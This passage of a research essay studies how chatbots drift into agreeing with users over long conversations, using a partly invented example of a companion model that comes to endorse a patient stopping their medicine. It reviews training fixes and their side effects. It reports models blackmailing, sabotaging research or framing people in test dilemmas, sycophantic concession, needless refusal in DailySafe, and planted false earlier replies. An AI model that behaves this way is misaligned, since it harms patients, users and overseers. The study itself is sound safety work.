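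Zheng and colleagues give less weight to earlier replies that differ more from what the reference copy would have written. A reply with a typical discrepancy gets a weight of 1/2, and one with three times that discrepancy gets 1/4. This raised accuracy by about three points, presumably because very odd replies make poor training material. In a safety application, though, the weighting would be worrying, because a blatant concession at turn 3 is the kind of reply that would differ most from the reference and so get the weakest correction.

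In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) train only the final reply. Their reference model sees the complete task from the start, and they argue that making earlier replies match it would leak information the user hadn't yet given. Zheng and colleagues avoid the leak by showing the reference only the messages sent so far. Lin and colleagues' method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on math problems revealed in pieces from 65.9% to 82.5%, while its accuracy on complete problems stayed at 90.2%. GRPO reached 74.8%, and fine-tuning on example answers brought no improvement.

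Lin and colleagues also ran what may be the most direct test of recovery. They gave the models complete math problems along with a wrong solution presented as the assistant's own earlier work. The original model's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%, but the trained model still got 89.3%. The training conversations contained the model's natural errors, not planted ones, so it had learned something more general than how to deal with one kind of trap. (Fine-tuning against many-shot attacks, by contrast, didn't slow the rate at which further examples swayed the model.)

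Deleting earlier replies when the model runs can also help, without any training. When Zheng and colleagues did this with the untrained model, accuracy rose from 16.8% to 54.5% on function calls and from 60.2% to 78.0% on math. But the model could no longer interpret a user's references to the deleted replies.

If cleaned-history training worked perfectly on the companion model, its reply at turn 12 would depend on the system prompt and the patient's messages but not on its own earlier replies. In the invented replays, that would lower the endorsement rate from 0.70 to about 0.12, the rate with neutral replies. The rate probably wouldn't fall much further, because the reference copy receives the same request for agreement and the same pushing. In practice it might stay higher, since cleaning leaves in patient messages that repeat the model's concession, such as "You said yourself it may be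 wrong for me." Cleaning also removes the model's suggestion at turn 1 to talk to the doctor, which protects the patient. Cleaned histories therefore suit cases where replays have shown that the model's own replies matter, but even then they don't address the effects of the system prompt and the user.

### Which reply should training correct?

Suppose a training run includes the medicine conversation as recorded, ending in an endorsement. In the invented regeneration results, the endorsement rate was 64% with none of the recorded replies kept, 55% with the first, 54% with the first two, 67% with the first three and 70% with all eleven. The recorded final reply makes the endorsement certain. Each reply can therefore get

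credit = endorsement rate before the reply − endorsement rate after it

The table compares this with two simpler rules. Under the shared penalty, a conversation scores 1 if it ends without an endorsement and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.36, so every reply in a conversation that ends with an endorsement gets −0.36 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

| Reply | Training only the final reply | Shared penalty | Credit from replays |
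|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1, suggests the doctor | no change | −0.36 | +0.09 |
| Turn 2 | no change | −0.36 | +0.01 |
| Turn 3, half agrees | no change | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Turns 4 to 11 | no change | −0.36 each | −0.03 in total |
| Turn 12, endorses stopping | penalized | −0.36 | −0.30 |

Training only the final reply may teach the model to hold firm at turn 12, but the model will still make the earlier half-agreement that makes holding firm difficult. A patient who stops reading after turn 3 will also never see the improved reply.

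The shared penalty punishes the suggestion to see the doctor as much as the endorsement. This unfairness averages out over many conversations, because those that start with the suggestion end well 45% of the time, compared with 36% overall. But a single ending is very weak evidence about any one reply. The effect of 0.09 is two standard errors from zero only after about 120 conversations with that opening, and the signal is weaker in longer conversations, where each reply matters less.

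Scoring every turn separately gives quicker feedback. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a judge model to rate each message from 0 to 1 for consistency with an assigned persona. Training on these ratings reduced inconsistency more than fine-tuning on examples did. But a judge can only penalize what looks bad. The warm replies at turns 4 to 11 might all lose points for looking sycophantic, although together they raised the endorsement rate by only 0.03. The model could then learn to be cold to frustrated patients, with little gain in safety.

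*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) addresses part of this problem by giving turns different weights. It runs each conversation several times and gives more weight to turns where the safety scores vary, for example because the model refuses in some runs and complies in others. Turn 3 would get a high weight if the companion model held firm there in some runs but not others. The method also accounts for the average level of safety, because a turn where the model always concedes shows no variation.

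### Could replay effects serve as rewards?

The last column of the table has the properties a reward should have. The first reply gets credit for protecting the patient, the concession gets blame, and the entries sum to the −0.36 for the whole conversation. Li and colleagues suggest that their single-reply edits could supply labels for methods that keep, downweight or discard earlier replies, but they caution that the edits aren't yet a validated way to choose replies during a live conversation.

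The most obvious obstacle is the amount of computation, since one conversation takes 15,600 replies at 200 runs per turn, and training needs thousands of conversations. With 20 runs per turn, each credit would have a standard error of up to 0.16, which is larger than any effect in the table except the last, but the credits could still be useful when averaged over a large training set. Developers could also train a small model to predict the probability of a bad ending from an unfinished conversation. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* is a partial precedent, with 1,522 turn labels across 824 conversations, but its labels cover only user messages, which training can't change.

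The user's side is harder to account for in training. Replays with fixed user messages can reward a reply that would have driven a real patient to argue harder or leave, while training with a simulated patient may teach the chatbot only what works on the simulation. A concession that the model nearly always makes would also earn almost no penalty. The developer then has to supply an example of a better reply, because the model won't produce one by chance.

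It's also debatable whether training should correct turn 3 at all. Telling a patient that their doubts make sense, and that the doctor should hear about them, could be reasonable. If that reply is dangerous mainly because the model later treats it as settled, training the later replies seems better than making the early ones less sympathetic. That would also help when another model or an attacker wrote the earlier replies. But no training will make the later replies fully reliable, so a developer might still want fewer risky concessions early on. Based on the numbers, which are invented, I would correct turn 12 first, and turn 3 only as far as its wording is wrong in itself.

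### What the training can cost

A model that learns to disregard its earlier replies may lose useful information along with the mistakes. In Li and colleagues' replays, 14.7% of successful conversations failed when the earlier replies were removed. Lin and colleagues checked for this using problems that required information from an earlier assistant message, and their trained model scored 82.5% on both these and the original problems. They describe the check as narrow. It covers one kind of math task, not less structured uses of in-context learning, such as when a user spends an hour teaching a chatbot a preferred writing style.

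Training a model to resist persistent users may also make it too cautious in long, innocent conversations. *DailySafe* gives an idea of this trade-off in existing models. When an earlier message made a plan dangerous, Claude Opus 5.5 went along with it in 3.3% of trials and GPT-6 Sol in 17.2%. When the earlier message had removed the danger, Claude went ahead in 73.3% of trials and GPT-6 Sol in 85.0%. Claude was therefore also more likely to hold back without a reason, although some of those replies may have been sensible questions rather than refusals. A safety test containing only the dangerous versions would not have detected this unnecessary caution.

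A third risk is stubbornness. In another of Lin and colleagues' tests, the user suggested a wrong answer to a math problem. The original model's accuracy fell to 63.1%, but the trained model's was 88.3%. Resisting the user is good when the user is wrong, but the test doesn't show what the trained model would do if its own answer was wrong and the user corrected it. In the medicine conversation, the patient might say at turn 8 that the doctor has approved stopping and has given them a schedule for reducing the dose. A model that had learned to treat every new message as more pressure would keep sending the patient back to the doctor.

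The paired conversations in *DailySafe* suggest a way to train against both faults. In one conversation of each pair, the user would repeat a demand more forcefully, and in the other they would give a new fact that ought to change the answer. Training would reward the model for holding its position in the first and changing it in the second. Zheng and colleagues raise a related concern, that better memory for a user's requirements could also make a harmful goal more persistent.

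### Does alignment training carry over?

A developer can't train on every subject that users might argue about, so it matters whether training on one kind of conversation improves a model's behavior in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on older Claude models at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model acting as an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

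An initial round of training on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, in which the assistant behaved well, reduced the model's rate of bad behavior only to 15%. When the example replies also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of the same kind brought it to about 1%. But training on such close copies of the test didn't improve the model's results on separate automated audits.

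A very different dataset, in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave careful advice, worked better. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the result from about 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, and the model trained on them did best on the broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

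Two other interventions transferred. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Adding varied system prompts and unused tools to harmlessness training made the model improve faster on the dilemmas. Some of those prompts described a situation that supposedly made it acceptable to help with a harmful request, much like operator text that can contribute to drift.

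In December 2026, Lindsey was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, from the same company, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious approach, training on examples of the right behavior, transferred badly. Their successes came from particular datasets, after many attempts, on a limited set of tests. Lindsey's remark is a general judgment, not a controlled comparison, but it comes seven months later and draws on experience with newer models. Broad transfer is evidently possible, but a developer shouldn't assume it without testing.

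Evidence from outside Anthropic is similarly mixed. Lin and colleagues trained only on math, yet average scores rose from 36.9 to 49.8 on five other kinds of task that users revealed in pieces. Training with GRPO on the same math problems lowered that average to 34.9. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behavior they had been trained on beforehand. The same medicine conversations might therefore teach one model to care about a patient's long-term interests and another only to mention doctors.

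None of these transfer experiments tested a model that gives way to a user over many turns. Kutasov and colleagues' dilemmas build the temptation into the starting situation, and in the accuracy tasks no one pushes for the wrong answer. To find out whether drift training carries over, a developer could train on arguments about medicines and test on a user who wants approval for sending their savings to someone they met online. The test should use a different system prompt, a longer conversation and, in some runs, earlier replies from another model. If the endorsement rate falls only when the subject is medicine, the training has taught the model about medicines without reducing its general tendency to drift.
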